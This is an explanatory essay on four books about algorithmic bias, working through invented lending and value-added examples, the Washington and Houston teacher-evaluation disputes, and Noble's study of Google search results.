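# Algorithmic bias in four popular books: the arguments of O'Neil, Noble, Benjamin and Broussard and the debate since

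## The four books and the ideas needed to follow them

Algorithmic bias is a computer system's unfair treatment of some groups of people. An algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a problem, and many organisations now use algorithms to judge people. Lenders use them to score applicants, employers to screen job-seekers, and courts to estimate who will offend again. An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people and so decides, or helps an official decide, how an institution treats them. Promoters of these systems often present them as fairer than the officials they replace, because a formula has no prejudices. Between 2016 and 2019, four American authors disputed that claim in books for readers well beyond computer science.

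Cathy O'Neil is a mathematician with a Harvard doctorate who left university teaching for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. After the financial crisis of 2008 she moved to a risk firm, joined the Occupy Wall Street protests and became a data scientist in online advertising, where she thought she saw the abuses of finance starting again. In the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026), she recalled that she first tried to warn other data scientists. They told her to keep quiet, so she wrote for the public instead. Her agent asked why she should be the one to take down data science, and she co-wrote a textbook on the subject partly to answer that question. Crown published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. It became a bestseller and later won the Mathematical Association of America's Euler Book Prize.

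Safiya Umoja Noble, an information scholar, worked in marketing and advertising for more than a decade before she trained in library and information science. Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (New York University Press, 2018) is a study of search engines, mainly Google. She wanted a public discussion, but she also wrote for her own profession. Part of the book is a history of library classification for librarians, who in her view seldom learn about bias in cataloguing.

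Meredith Broussard is a software developer turned data journalist who teaches at New York University. Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence* (MIT Press, 2018) is a guide to how computers work and where they stop being useful. It seems to be written for general readers, and Aggarwal (2019), reviewing it for a London School of Economics blog, found it accessible and often entertaining.

The latest of the four books is *Race After Technology*, published by Polity in 2019 and written by Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton. Benjamin told Hesselbein (2025) that she had been writing for organisations and social movements, and that it still surprised her when teachers assigned the book. But Polity's page for the book offered a video call with her to classes that adopted it in 2019–2020.

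Two other books from the period cover related subjects. *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale, is about secret algorithms in finance, search and reputation. *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, examines the automated systems that poor Americans meet when they seek welfare or housing.

### How a scoring model is built

Most of these systems are built around a model. O'Neil uses the word for any abstract representation of a process, including her own guesses about what her children will eat for dinner. In the narrower sense that matters more for this debate, a model is a formula, usually fitted to past data, that turns facts about a case into a prediction or a score. The formula can be simple. O'Neil told SuperDataScience that some of the scores judges consult in sentencing are only questionnaires with the points added up.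 A small invented lender is therefore enough to show the parts.

The lender works in a city with a western and an eastern district. Its past cases are the records of 1,000 finished loans, 600 to people in the west and 400 to people in the east. The lender picks default as its target, the recorded quantity that the model is fitted to predict. Default means that the borrower stopped paying and the lender wrote off the debt. The lender then picks three inputs, facts it will know about a new applicant on the day of the application: earlier missed payments, years in the current job, and district.

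Fitting comes next. Each input gets a weight, a number that fixes how far that input moves the score. A computer searches for the weights whose predictions for the 1,000 old loans come closest to what the borrowers actually did. Suppose that the search ends with this formula:

score = 20 + 15 × (missed payments) − 2 × (years in job) + 10 (if the applicant lives in the east)

The score is the estimated chance of default, in per cent. A western applicant with one missed payment and three years in the job scores 20 + 15 − 6 = 29. An eastern applicant with the same history scores 39.

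To turn scores into decisions, the lender must choose a cut-off. Suppose it earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $700 on a default. At a 30 per cent chance of default, the expected gain and loss are equal, since 0.7 × $300 and 0.3 × $700 both come to $210. The lender therefore refuses anyone who scores 30 or more, so the western applicant gets the loan and the eastern applicant does not. Data alone could not have produced this cut-off, because it depends on whose gains and losses the lender decides to count. Here the lender counted only its own, leaving out the losses of people it refused who would have repaid.

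### How unfairness enters, and how to describe it

The lender's own staff helped cause the pattern in the records that gave the east its ten extra points, though the lender may feel that it has merely followed the facts. Suppose that loan officers had for years charged eastern borrowers more interest than western borrowers with the same income and history. Larger instalments are harder to keep up, so more eastern borrowers defaulted. The computer cannot distinguish defaults caused by high interest from those that would have happened anyway. It fits its weights to both, so the officers' past decisions still affect the formula after the officers have left.

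In this example, most of the city's Black residents also live in the east. The application form has no question about race and the formula has no term for it, yet the ten points fall mostly on Black applicants. District is acting as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for something else. Benjamin writes that geography is a reliable proxy for race in a country as segregated as the United States. O'Neil argues that people who build harmful models often lack data on the behaviour they care about, so they use substitutes, such as a zip code in place of evidence that a particular person repays loans. Deleting the race column does nothing about either problem. Deleting the district as well would help somewhat, unless another input, such as the applicant's old school, follows the same boundary.

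A badly chosen target can do damage even when the past decisions were fair and no input tracks race. Suppose write-offs are slow to show up in the accounts, so the lender fits its model to late payments instead. Many people who work irregular shifts pay a week late but still repay every dollar. The new model may predict lateness very accurately, but it will reject these people even though their late payments cost the lender almost nothing. If irregular shifts are more common among the city's Black workers, they will be wrongly rejected more often. Late payment is itself a proxy for failure to repay, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the check would use the same target.

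The lender returns to its original target, default, and tests its model on the 1,000 old loans, whose outcomes it already knows. The model "flags" a borrower if it gives them a score of 30 or more.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 600 | 400 |
| Defaulted | 60 | 80 |
| Repaid | 540 | 320 |
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 160 |
| Flagged, but repaid | 54 | 96 |

The base rate is the share of a group to whom the predicted event happens. Here it is 10 per cent in the west (60 of 600) and 20 per cent in the east (80 of 400). A false positive is a person the model flags but to whom the event does not happen, here someone marked as a likely defaulter who repaid. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among all those to whom the event did not happen. In the west that is 54 of 540, or 10 per cent; in the east it is 96 of 320, or 30 per cent. An easy mistake is to divide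 by the number of people flagged, which gives the share of flags that were wrong. Of the people flagged, 40 per cent defaulted in each district, so the lender could call its model even-handed, while an eastern borrower could point to a false positive rate three times as high as in the west. Both calculations are correct, and much of the dispute over risk scores in court is about which comparison should count.

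The lender could fill in that table only because it had lent to all 1,000 people. Once the cut-off is in force, it stops lending to anyone the model flags and no longer finds out which of them would have repaid. The model's false positives no longer appear in its records, so the model looks better to the lender than it is. Some of the refused applicants borrow elsewhere at a higher rate and miss a payment, which adds 15 points to their score when they apply again. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs shape the data later used to run or judge it.

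O'Neil contrasts such cases with the models that baseball teams use. Statisticians can compare their predictions with the results of a dozen or so games a day through the season, see where they went wrong and adjust the models. The lender can make that comparison only for the people it accepted.

### What the authors share and where they part

All four writers argue that models carry human choices, and that looking neutral protects those choices from challenge. The Los Angeles Times (2016) quotes O'Neil's short version, "Models are opinions embedded in mathematics", and the lender's target and cut-off are opinions in this sense. Noble likewise stresses that people write the formulas and bring their values to the work. The Harvard Gazette (2016) summarised O'Neil as warning of biases disguised as fact. Benjamin adds that a customer can report a racist banker or shopkeeper, but may have no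 such person to report when software does the sorting. She also quotes Broussard's remark that many people have come to assume that "computers get it right and people get it wrong". Benjamin acknowledges how close these ideas are to hers, citing O'Neil and listing Noble's and Broussard's terms among the "cousin concepts" of her own.

The four writers disagree about what mainly goes wrong. For O'Neil, it is something like statistical malpractice. Her "weapons of math destruction" are opaque models, used at scale, that do damage. She calls the baseball models fair, so a model can pass her test if it is built on relevant data, open to inspection and regularly corrected. Noble points to commercial incentives. Google depends on advertising, and she doubts that such a company will put the most reliable information first. Her case fits the lender least well, because a search engine ranks pages,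 not applicants. Benjamin locates the fault in racism that shapes technology from the design stage onward, often with no racist programmer involved. Her term "New Jim Code" covers tools that reproduce racial inequality while seeming more objective than the discrimination of the past. Broussard blames overconfidence in technology, or "technochauvinism", the belief that a technological solution is always the best one. Heath (2021), in a review of *Artificial Unintelligence*, glosses the term as overreliance, and it applies well beyond race and scoring, including to driverless cars. These differences extend to remedies. Aggarwal reports that Broussard calls for more racial and gender diversity in the technology industry, whereas Benjamin thinks a more diverse team is not enough to cure discriminatory design.

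## O'Neil: secret scores applied to millions and never checked

In her first chapter, O'Neil uses a prison questionnaire to explain what makes a model a weapon of math destruction. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised asks prisoners about their past, their families and their friends. By her count at least 24 American states used it, and in some of them judges consulted the scores in sentencing. O'Neil asks whether the people a model scores can see how it works, or even that it exists, whether it works against their interests and damages their lives, and whether it can spread to very large numbers of people. She calls these criteria opacity, damage and scale, and she thinks the questionnaire meets all three.

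These tests are fairly loose. O'Neil counts models whose scores people can sometimes see, models that are still small but look likely to grow, and models that help many of the people they score. She answers quibbles by saying that so many people suffer. Under these tests, a model could qualify even if it did less harm than the officials it replaced.

Her argument also depends on a point outside the three tests, which is that the models she criticizes lack the steady correction she admires in baseball's models. Employers who turn away applicants with poor credit, and lenders who refuse them loans, never find out which rejections were mistakes. Some owners of these models get misleading feedback. For example, a lender may take growing revenue as proof that its model's predictions about people are accurate.

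O'Neil also writes that the privileged "are processed more by people, the masses by machines". She argues that scoring is cheap in bulk, so a fast-food chain will use it where an expensive law firm relies on recommendations and interviews. That is plausible, but she supports it with examples rather than a count of cases, and her own material doesn't always fit. College rankings, for instance, judge rich universities by formula.

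Those rankings are one of her main cases. Colleges chase whatever the *U.S. News* formula rewards. Baylor University paid for admitted students to retake an entrance test, and Iona College admitted to inflating its data for nine years. Families hire coaches who model an applicant's chances, and the resulting contest, as the Klingenstein Center's *Breaking Math* summarizes it, "tilts against needy students". She argues that credit scores create a feedback loop through the job market. Employers who check scores turn away people with low ones, and being out of work lowers their scores further. In her chapter on insurance, she objects to car insurers setting prices partly by credit score, because careful drivers then pay more for having been short of money. Other chapters cover crime forecasts and personality tests for job applicants.

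### The firing of Sarah Wysocki

The book opens with a case from Washington, D.C. In 2007 a new mayor, Adrian Fenty, took over a school system where only about half of high-school students graduated, and he hired Michelle Rhee to run it. Two years later Rhee introduced IMPACT, which gave every teacher a yearly score and tied pay and dismissal to it. For some teachers, part of the score was "value-added", an estimate of the teacher's contribution to pupils' test results after allowing for things outside the teacher's control. The district paid a research firm, Mathematica, to calculate it.

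*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) sets out the rules. For teachers of reading and maths in grades four to eight, value-added made up 50 per cent of the score, classroom observation 35 per cent, support for the school community 10 per cent and the whole school's test growth 5 per cent. Each component was scored from 1 to 4, and the district multiplied the weighted average by 100. It immediately dismissed teachers who scored below 175. It rated those who scored from 175 to 249 "minimally effective" and dismissed them if they got that rating twice in a row.

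In July 2011 the district fired 206 teachers for poor performance. One was Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School, where four out of five pupils were poor enough to qualify for subsidized meals. O'Neil took much of the story from a Washington Post article, *‘Creative ... motivating’ and fired* (Turque, 2012), and left out some of its facts. She writes that Wysocki "didn't seem to have any reason to worry", but Wysocki had already been rated "minimally effective" after her first year, when observers put her just short of effective and her value-added score was low. She began her second year knowing that she would lose her job if she got the same rating again.

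In her second year, observers gave her teaching 3.2 out of 4, and the assistant principal urged her to share her methods with colleagues. But her pupils averaged 54.2 out of 99 in reading, where Mathematica had predicted 59, and in maths they fell more than six points short of the prediction. Because of how the components were weighted, these results could pull her total below 250 despite her good observations. Her observation score was worth 0.35 × 320 = 112 points, and her two small components added 45 if they averaged 3. She then needed 93 points from value-added to reach 250, which means a rating of about 1.9. The district had set the scale so that an average teacher got 2.5.

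Wysocki's explanation for the gap was that someone might have altered some of her pupils' earlier answer sheets, in which case the model started from false scores and predicted too much progress. Fourteen of her 25 pupils came from Barnard Elementary, one of 41 schools where the test publisher had found an unusual number of wrong answers erased and corrected in spring 2010. At Barnard, 29 per cent of fourth-graders had reached the advanced level in reading, about five times the district average, but Wysocki said some of the pupils she received from there could barely read. She had written to her supervisors in February 2011, before the tests and before she lost her job, that she was getting nervous about the tests.

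The district also knew of the general problem. In *When Value-Added Scores Don’t Make Sense*, Loewus (2012) recalled pointing out in July 2011 that officials were calculating value-added from the scores of 100 schools still under investigation. Jason Kamras, who had created IMPACT, called the Barnard figures "suggestive" but said that nothing could be done without clear evidence. Wysocki appealed, but the panel answered that cheating was outside its remit and that her score therefore remained valid.

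Nobody has proved that anyone tampered with her pupils' tests, and tampering in spring 2010 could not explain her low value-added score in her first year, when she taught different children. O'Neil suspects that fourth-grade teachers changed answers because IMPACT threatened their jobs and offered them bonuses. But Dee and Wyckoff note that the most prominent allegations date from before IMPACT, and that security firms later found critical violations in no more than a dozen classrooms a year. Still, the panel's refusal to look at the evidence is the strongest part of O'Neil's story. She argues that the victims of such systems have to meet a far higher standard of proof than the systems themselves, which was true in this case.

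The ending of O'Neil's account is weaker. Wysocki soon found work in Fairfax County, Virginia, and O'Neil concludes that a poor school had lost a good teacher to a rich one. The county is affluent, but Turque describes the new school as "not a cushy suburban posting", and half of Wysocki's class there were children of immigrants.

### How much a class of 25 can show

O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher by 25 or 30 pupils. Whether she is right depends on some arithmetic that her introduction doesn't do. In simplified form, a value-added model looks like this:

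pupil's score this year = a + b × (score last year) + c × (pupil's circumstances) + teacher's effect + everything else

A computer fits a, b and c to the results of pupils across the city. In Washington the circumstances included special education, English proficiency, attendance and eligibility for meal subsidies. The first three terms give each pupil a predicted score, and the teacher's estimated effect is the average gap between actual and predicted scores in the class. That average also includes the "everything else", such as illness, a family crisis or lucky guesses.

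Suppose that teachers' true effects have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.15, in units where the standard deviation of all pupils' scores is 1. Suppose also that pupils score above or below their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.6, for reasons that are unrelated to the teacher and don't affect classmates. The average for a class of 25 then has a typical error of 0.6 ÷ √25 = 0.12, almost as large as the differences the district wants to measure. When both figures are squared so that they can be compared as shares of the total variation, true differences contribute 0.0225 and luck contributes 0.0144. About 61 per cent of the variation in one year's estimates is therefore real and 39 per cent is noise. An exactly average teacher would look at least 0.15 below average in about one year out of nine.

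If a district fired the teachers with the lowest 5 per cent of one-year estimates, and the distributions were bell-shaped, slightly fewer than half of those fired would truly belong in the lowest 5 per cent. But fewer than one in a hundred would be better than average, so "laughable" is too strong. The estimate is bad at identifying exactly who the worst teachers are but fairly good at telling weak ones from strong ones. Averaging three years of classes would raise the share of the variation that is real to about 82 per cent.

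These assumptions favor the model, because some errors, such as those caused by tampering, affect a whole class and do not average out. Suppose someone had raised the earlier scores of 14 pupils in a class of 25 by half a standard deviation each, and that b is 0.7. The model would then predict scores 0.35 too high for each of them, and the teacher's estimate would fall by 14/25 × 0.35, or about 0.2. That is enough to make an average teacher look like one in the bottom tenth. A bigger class with the same share of altered scores would not reduce the error.

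### The reply from Mathematica

Alex Resch, who had built value-added models for Washington, answered O'Neil on Mathematica's website. Resch agreed that people can misuse value-added but thought many of the book's claims were "hyped". Resch argued that no district judged teachers on value-added alone. In Washington, only about 20 per cent of teachers had such scores, and the district later cut the scores' weight from 50 per cent to 35.

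Resch is clearly right about the number of teachers affected. O'Neil writes that Mathematica's scoring system tagged Wysocki and 205 others as failures, which cannot be true of most of them if most teachers had no value-added score. According to Education Next's *Professor Pallas's Inept, Irresponsible Attack on DCPS*, value-added scores had figured in 26 of the previous year's 165 dismissals. The case also fits poorly with O'Neil's test of scale, because Mathematica scored only 471 teachers in Wysocki's year. The numbers become large only because similar systems spread to other states.

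The point about multiple measures is less conclusive. Ravitch (2016), in *Cathy O’Neill The Fallacy of VAM as One of Multiple Measures*, reported that it was the most common question on O'Neil's book tour. A component's influence depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its official weight. If observers gave every teacher between 3.0 and 3.4 while value-added ran from 1.5 to 3.5, then under Washington's original weights observation could move a teacher's total by at most 14 points and value-added by 100. Lowering value-added's weight still matters. If the district had moved those 15 percentage points to observation in 2011, Wysocki would have needed a value-added rating of about 1.3 instead of 1.9, under the same assumption about her other components.

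Resch also rejected the charge that nobody could tell when the model was wrong, arguing that district leaders would notice if value-added regularly disagreed with classroom observation, and that a badly run district would lose pupils to charter schools. This is a reasonable check on the model as a whole, but it gives little protection to an individual teacher. Wysocki's two measures did disagree, and Turque reports that Kamras called this "quite rare" and stood by the result. But O'Neil goes too far in saying that nobody can appeal. Dee and Wyckoff found that 85 of the 436 teachers initially rated minimally effective in 2010 got the rating changed, as did 3 of 303 in 2011, Wysocki's year.

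Her worst error is calling the Washington model "a fiercely guarded corporate secret". Resch pointed to five public technical reports covering 2010 to 2014, and to free program code very similar to the district's. One of the reports, *Measuring Value Added in DC 2011-2012*, lists the weights the model gave to pupils' characteristics. Teachers had still struggled to get answers at first. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, pressed Kamras for months, and he told her to wait for a forthcoming report. Publishing a method also doesn't ensure that people apply it correctly. Ujifusa (2014), in *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in ‘Value Added’ Scores*, reported that Mathematica had miscalculated the scores of 44 teachers for 2012–13, a tenth of those it scored. Half of the 44 received ratings that were too low, and the district had fired one teacher as a result.

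### What happened to Washington's teachers and pupils

After the district fires a teacher, O'Neil asks, "how does it ever learn if it was right? It doesn't." Outside researchers have since found ways to investigate. Dee and Wyckoff compared teachers who scored just below 250, and so faced dismissal if they did not improve, with teachers who scored just above. It is mostly chance which side of the line these teachers fall on, so any later differences between the groups are probably due to the threat of dismissal. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

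The threat of dismissal had no clear effect in IMPACT's first year, but it had a large one after the second, when the district had shown that it would fire people for repeated low ratings. About 20 per cent of teachers just above the line left by the next year, and the share was 11 percentage points higher among those just below it. Threatened teachers who stayed raised their IMPACT scores by 12.6 points, or 0.27 of a standard deviation. Teachers at the top of the scale who had just qualified for a chance at a permanent pay rise gained about 11 points, although that result weakened when the researchers looked only at teachers very close to the qualifying line.

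The study measures improvement by IMPACT's own scores, and O'Neil's complaint is that such systems are validated by their own results. Some of the evidence partly answers this objection. Part of the gain among threatened teachers came from their pupils' test results, and outside observers recorded almost the same improvement as principals did. But the What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, decided that the working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked information reviewers needed to check whether the two groups had been alike at the start.

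Evidence on pupils came later. Education Week (2019) reported on two further papers, one of which found that achievement rose when struggling teachers left. This bears directly on O'Neil's question, because if the low scores had been noise, replacing those teachers should have made no difference on average. But the achievement was still measured by tests. For effects beyond school, Dee and Wyckoff cite the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, who linked a large city's school records to tax data. Pupils of teachers with high value-added were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults, so value-added can reflect lasting effects on pupils. But those teachers' jobs did not depend on the scores, so they had less reason to teach to the test or tamper with it.

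Blazar (2025), in *Learning from teacher evaluations that work*, reviews ten years of IMPACT and finds racial disparities that O'Neil's account of Wysocki doesn't cover. In the early years, the district immediately dismissed close to 4 per cent of Black teachers in their first four years of teaching, against 1 per cent of white teachers with the same experience. Nearly 25 per cent of white veterans earned the top rating, compared with just over 10 per cent of Black veterans. The threat of dismissal had no measurable effect on the later performance of Black novices, while white novices improved by 0.6 of a standard deviation. The gaps narrowed but did not close after the district revised the system. Not all of this can be attributed to an algorithm, because most teachers had no value-added score and human observers supplied 75 per cent of their total.

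Other places copied Washington with much less success. Dee and Wyckoff acknowledged in Education Next that most states with new evaluation systems saw little change in the share of teachers rated below effective. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023), Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues compared states that introduced the reforms in different years and found no effect, on average, on pupils' test scores or high-school graduation. O'Neil could fairly say that teachers across the country bore the risks of these systems and pupils got little in return. But that is a different failing from the one she described, because most states may never have acted on the ratings at all.

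### Houston and the right to check a score

Houston was a good example of a secret model, unlike Washington. From 2011 to 2015 its school district rated teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software compared the growth in scores of each teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its margin of error. The district rated teachers ineffective if they scored −2 or below, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of them. Seven teachers and their union sued.

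The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes a system that nobody outside SAS could check. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the teachers and the district, which did not audit the scores it received. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher had. The district also told teachers that it would not correct an individual teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change everyone else's results. Judge Stephen Smith saw "house-of-cards fragility" in this, because one teacher's score depended on the accuracy of all the others.

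Smith relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because experts agree on how to detect cocaine but disagree about how to measure good teaching. He therefore allowed a trial on the teachers' claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure.

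The judge rejected the teachers' other claims. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions, but he held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of their own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test growth. The surviving claim concerned only whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, not whether they measured good teaching. The district settled in October 2017 without a trial. According to the union's statement, reprinted by Ravitch (2017) in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the main term was that the district would not dismiss a teacher based on a value-added score that the teacher could not independently test or challenge. According to Education Week (2017), the case was one of more than a dozen such lawsuits that teachers' unions had brought around the country.

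The case also casts some doubt on Resch's argument that classroom observation provides a check on value-added scores. Houston's teachers alleged that supervisors had to adjust their observation ratings to match the software's scores. The district denied it, and the court did not decide the question. If the teachers were right, agreement between the two measures would not have shown that the scores were accurate.

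### Is the model to blame?

In *Value Added Is a Chainsaw* (2016), Resch's colleague Steve Glazerman compared value-added to a dangerous tool with proper uses, rather than to a weapon as O'Neil had. He argued that O'Neil blames a formula for what politicians and officials decided to do with it. Mathematica's equation did not require Washington to give value-added half the weight. New York chose 20 per cent, and Tennessee and Minnesota set a ceiling of 35. The equation also did not set the cut-off at 250 or stop the appeals panel from looking into the Barnard tests.

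O'Neil has an answer, because her definition of a model includes its owner's idea of success. By that definition, the weights and the cut-off are part of the model, so their political origin supports her case. In a passage quoted in Schrag's *Review of Weapons of Math Destruction*, she calls the choice of which data to use "fundamentally moral". She also says that Washington's reward for using the system was political, a sense that officials were fixing the schools.

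Some of this disagreement is only about what to call a model, but the two views lead to different remedies. If value-added scores measure nothing real, a district should give them no weight. If the problem is how officials use the scores, they can average several years, lower the weight, let teachers check their scores and hear evidence that the data are wrong. The results from Washington favour the second view. O'Neil is more persuasive when she argues that officials seldom make these changes unprompted because a precise number from an outside firm lets them treat a doubtful decision as already made. Washington eventually cut the weight, after Wysocki had started teaching in Virginia.

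## Noble: search engines that profit from racist and sexist results

Unlike the teachers in O'Neil's book, the people in Safiya Noble's book don't receive scores, because a search engine ranks web pages. But the order of those pages affects what strangers read about these people.

In 2009 a friend told Noble to see what happened when she googled "black girls". She found pornography and assumed it was an aberration. Some time later (she gives autumn 2010 in one place and spring 2011 in another), her stepdaughter and some cousins were visiting, and she tried the same words while looking for things that might interest them. Google again returned a page of pornography, although she had not typed "porn" or "sex" and thought that all the Black feminist texts she had read on that laptop would have influenced the results.

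Noble began a pilot study in 2010 and collected results until 2016. Her first chapter covers 2009 to 2015, and its earliest dated screenshot of a search for "black girls" is from September 2011. She counted words in that month's results, opened the top unpaid link and the top advertisement, and compared what she found with older American stereotypes of Black women. The excerpt in Time gives the counts, including "sugary" twice and "porn star", "hard-core" and "teen" once each. She kept checking the phrase at least once a month. She also saved the endings Google suggested for "why are black women so", and the pictures it returned for "beautiful", "ugly" and "professor style". According to Digital Trends, she ran similar searches for Asian girls and Latinas, in case the first result was a fluke, and often got pornography for those too.

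In *What Search Engines Say About Women*, a 2012 article for the magazine *Bitch*, Noble describes how she presented the problem to her students. She asked them to imagine her nieces' friends using Google to learn about Black accomplishments, perhaps for a book report.

### How links, clicks and advertising could produce the page

This could have happened without anyone at Google planning it. Google keeps its ranking rules secret, so Noble could not trace the cause of any particular results page, but the publicly known parts of the process are enough to explain such a page.

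A search engine has to match words. Adult sites call grown women "girls" and often sort them by race, so they use the phrase "black girls" constantly. A page about hair or homework that a Black girl might enjoy may not contain the phrase. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, made a similar point to The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology companies. She thought pornographers had probably done better than people writing for young Black women at producing material that Google could connect with "Black girls".

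Links then help to put the matching pages in order. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, borrowed an idea from the study of academic citations and treated a link to a page as a vote for it. Their original formula, PageRank, is roughly this:

rank of a page = 0.15 + 0.85 × (for every page that links to it, that page's rank ÷ its number of links, all added up)

Suppose a charity that teaches Black girls to program has links from two school websites, each with a rank of 1 and five outgoing links. The charity's rank is 0.15 + 0.85 × (1/5 + 1/5) = 0.49. A pornographer sets up 30 empty sites that all link only to the same adult page. Nobody links to the empty sites, so each has the minimum rank of 0.15, but together they raise the adult page's rank to 0.15 + 0.85 × (30 × 0.15), or about 4, which is eight times the charity's. Such schemes are less likely to work in practice, because Google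 has long tried to catch them and combines links with many other signals. But site owners keep trying, and search engine optimisation, the legal trade in improving a site's position, is worth billions of dollars. An adult business is more likely than a volunteer group to have the money for it.

Clicks can then reinforce the order. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who studies search engines, says in WGBH's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google for Information About Race* (2017) that the top two results draw half of all clicks. If 100 people search for "black girls", 60 might want pornography and click on it, and the other 40 might give up, as Noble did when she closed the laptop. Google would then have 60 clicks in favour of the adult pages and none for the charity, which was on page three. This is a feedback loop like the lender's, because Google does not find out whether people would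 have liked pages they never saw.

Advertisers choose the search terms they want their ads to appear beside, and pay Google when someone clicks. Adult businesses bought the search term "black girls", and Google did not block explicit ads until 2014. Blame is hard to assign in this market. According to The Markup, the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for traditionally Black names were far more likely to bring up ads for arrest records. Google responded that advertisers choose their own keywords, and one of the advertisers said it had no technology for connecting a name with a race.

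### Is Google only a mirror?

Google usually defends its results by saying that they reflect the web. A United Nations campaign in October 2013 relied on much the same idea. For the campaign, an advertising agency in Dubai printed Google's suggested endings for phrases such as "women should" over the mouths of women in photographs, to show how common sexist beliefs still were. Noble thought the campaign was important but objected that it blamed the people who search rather than the search engine.

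Noble argues that a ranking requires choices, and that Google makes them. Google decides how much a link or a click should count, and a different rule would produce a different page of results from the same web. It also earns money from the page and changes results when it has a reason to. By 2002, two Harvard researchers had found that Google was filtering out neo-Nazi sites in countries such as France and Germany to comply with local law. Yet when Jewish groups complained about antisemitic sites near the top of the results for "Jew", Google mostly posted an explanation and advised people to search for "Jewish people". Noble still found antisemitic sites in the results for "Jew" in 2012.

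The same pattern appeared in 2016, when Kabir Ali, a Black teenager in Virginia, filmed himself searching Google for pictures of "three black teenagers", which returned mug shots, and "three white teenagers", which returned cheerful stock images. Google described the results as an anomaly beyond its control, and Noble asked a reporter, "If Google isn't responsible for its algorithm, then who is?" The results soon improved, which Noble takes as proof that Google could fix them, though the publicity may have helped by adding new pages about the phrase to the web.

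Noble is right that Google can act, but it is harder to say how it should. Many people who typed "black girls" probably did want pornography, and a company that wants satisfied customers might reasonably take their clicks into account. The best reply is that an adult who wants pornography can add a word to the query, while a child has no warning that she needs to exclude it. Noble is also uncomfortable with quiet intervention, and calls it "equally troubling" that Google removed neo-Nazi pages without telling the people who searched.

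She is less convincing about money. She writes that results which don't look like advertising "are in fact influenced by the advertising algorithm". Her evidence is a warning in Brin and Page's student paper that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers, and a 2010 report by a consumer group that Google placed its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, above their rivals. The report suggests that Google would alter a ranking for its own benefit. But neither source shows that an adult site could pay for a higher place in the unpaid results, and Google says that it does not sell places there. Noble does not need this claim, because Google did sell the advertisements at the side of the page. However, she gives no figure for what Google earned from them, so "profit from racism" describes a possible motive of unknown size.

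### A historian tries two searches

In early February 2018, shortly before the book came out, Noble posted a link to its Amazon page on Twitter. In its description of the book, the publisher said that a search for "Black girls" was likely to bring up "Big Booty" and other explicit terms, and that results for "white girls" were "radically different". Alexander Magoun, a historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), tried both searches.

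Ferguson reports in *In Search of Black and White* that the first page of results for "black girls" began with Black Girls Code, which teaches programming, followed by a dance video, a video of a fight, two news articles and the organisation Black Girls Rock. The page for "white girls" was entirely about the 2016 film *White Girl*. Magoun wrote from the IEEE history centre's account that the results didn't quite match Noble's thesis, though he thought some image results were "arguably far worse". Noble replied that results change and that her thesis did not depend on comparing two of them, and she asked whether he had read the book. He said he was responding to the Amazon description. After many angry replies, he apologised for "unprofessional & disrespectful remarks" about a book he had not read, and Noble accepted the apology.

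Noble's supporters thought Magoun had used a powerful institution's name to dismiss a Black woman's research without reading it. Flaherty (2018) reported in Inside Higher Ed that some scholars called his comments dismissive, inappropriate or racist. Digital Humanities Now's *Sexism, Twitter, and ‘Algorithms of Oppression’* collected responses, including an essay by a white male academic who urged other men to stop questioning women of colour, and a news story reporting that the IEEE centre had later deleted the apology. Ferguson, writing as a conservative, argued that a mob had punished Magoun for checking a fact, and that his only real offence was using a corporate account to express a personal opinion.

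Magoun was right about the description, which used the present tense for results that Google had changed in 2012, as Noble reports in her book. But a search in 2018 is not evidence about a page from 2011, and he should not have told the institute's followers that his results didn't match the thesis of a book he hadn't seen. He could have made better objections if he had read the first chapter.

### What a handful of screenshots can support

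Noble describes her sample as "only a handful of illustrative searches". These prove that the pages existed, and her monthly checks make it very unlikely that the results for "black girls" were a passing accident. But her searches cannot show how often Google returned such pages, or whether other search engines did better. To find out, a researcher would combine each racial group with "girls", "boys", "women" and "men", run every phrase from several places with the same adult filter setting, and have people who didn't know the purpose of the study classify the results.

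The comparison with white girls matters most, because without it the searches might show only that Google treated girls badly. The Markup reports that when Noble had her students run the searches, "White girls" produced tamer pages. But in the excerpt in Time, she includes white girls among the groups that Google's 2013 results commercialised, sexualised or made into curiosities. A count would have shown how large the gap was. Noble defends her approach as close reading, which is common in Black feminist scholarship and is used to interpret what a result means rather than measure how often it appears. That is a fair way to interpret one page, but it doesn't support her claim that the page is "emblematic of Google's ongoing dynamic", because that claim is about frequency.

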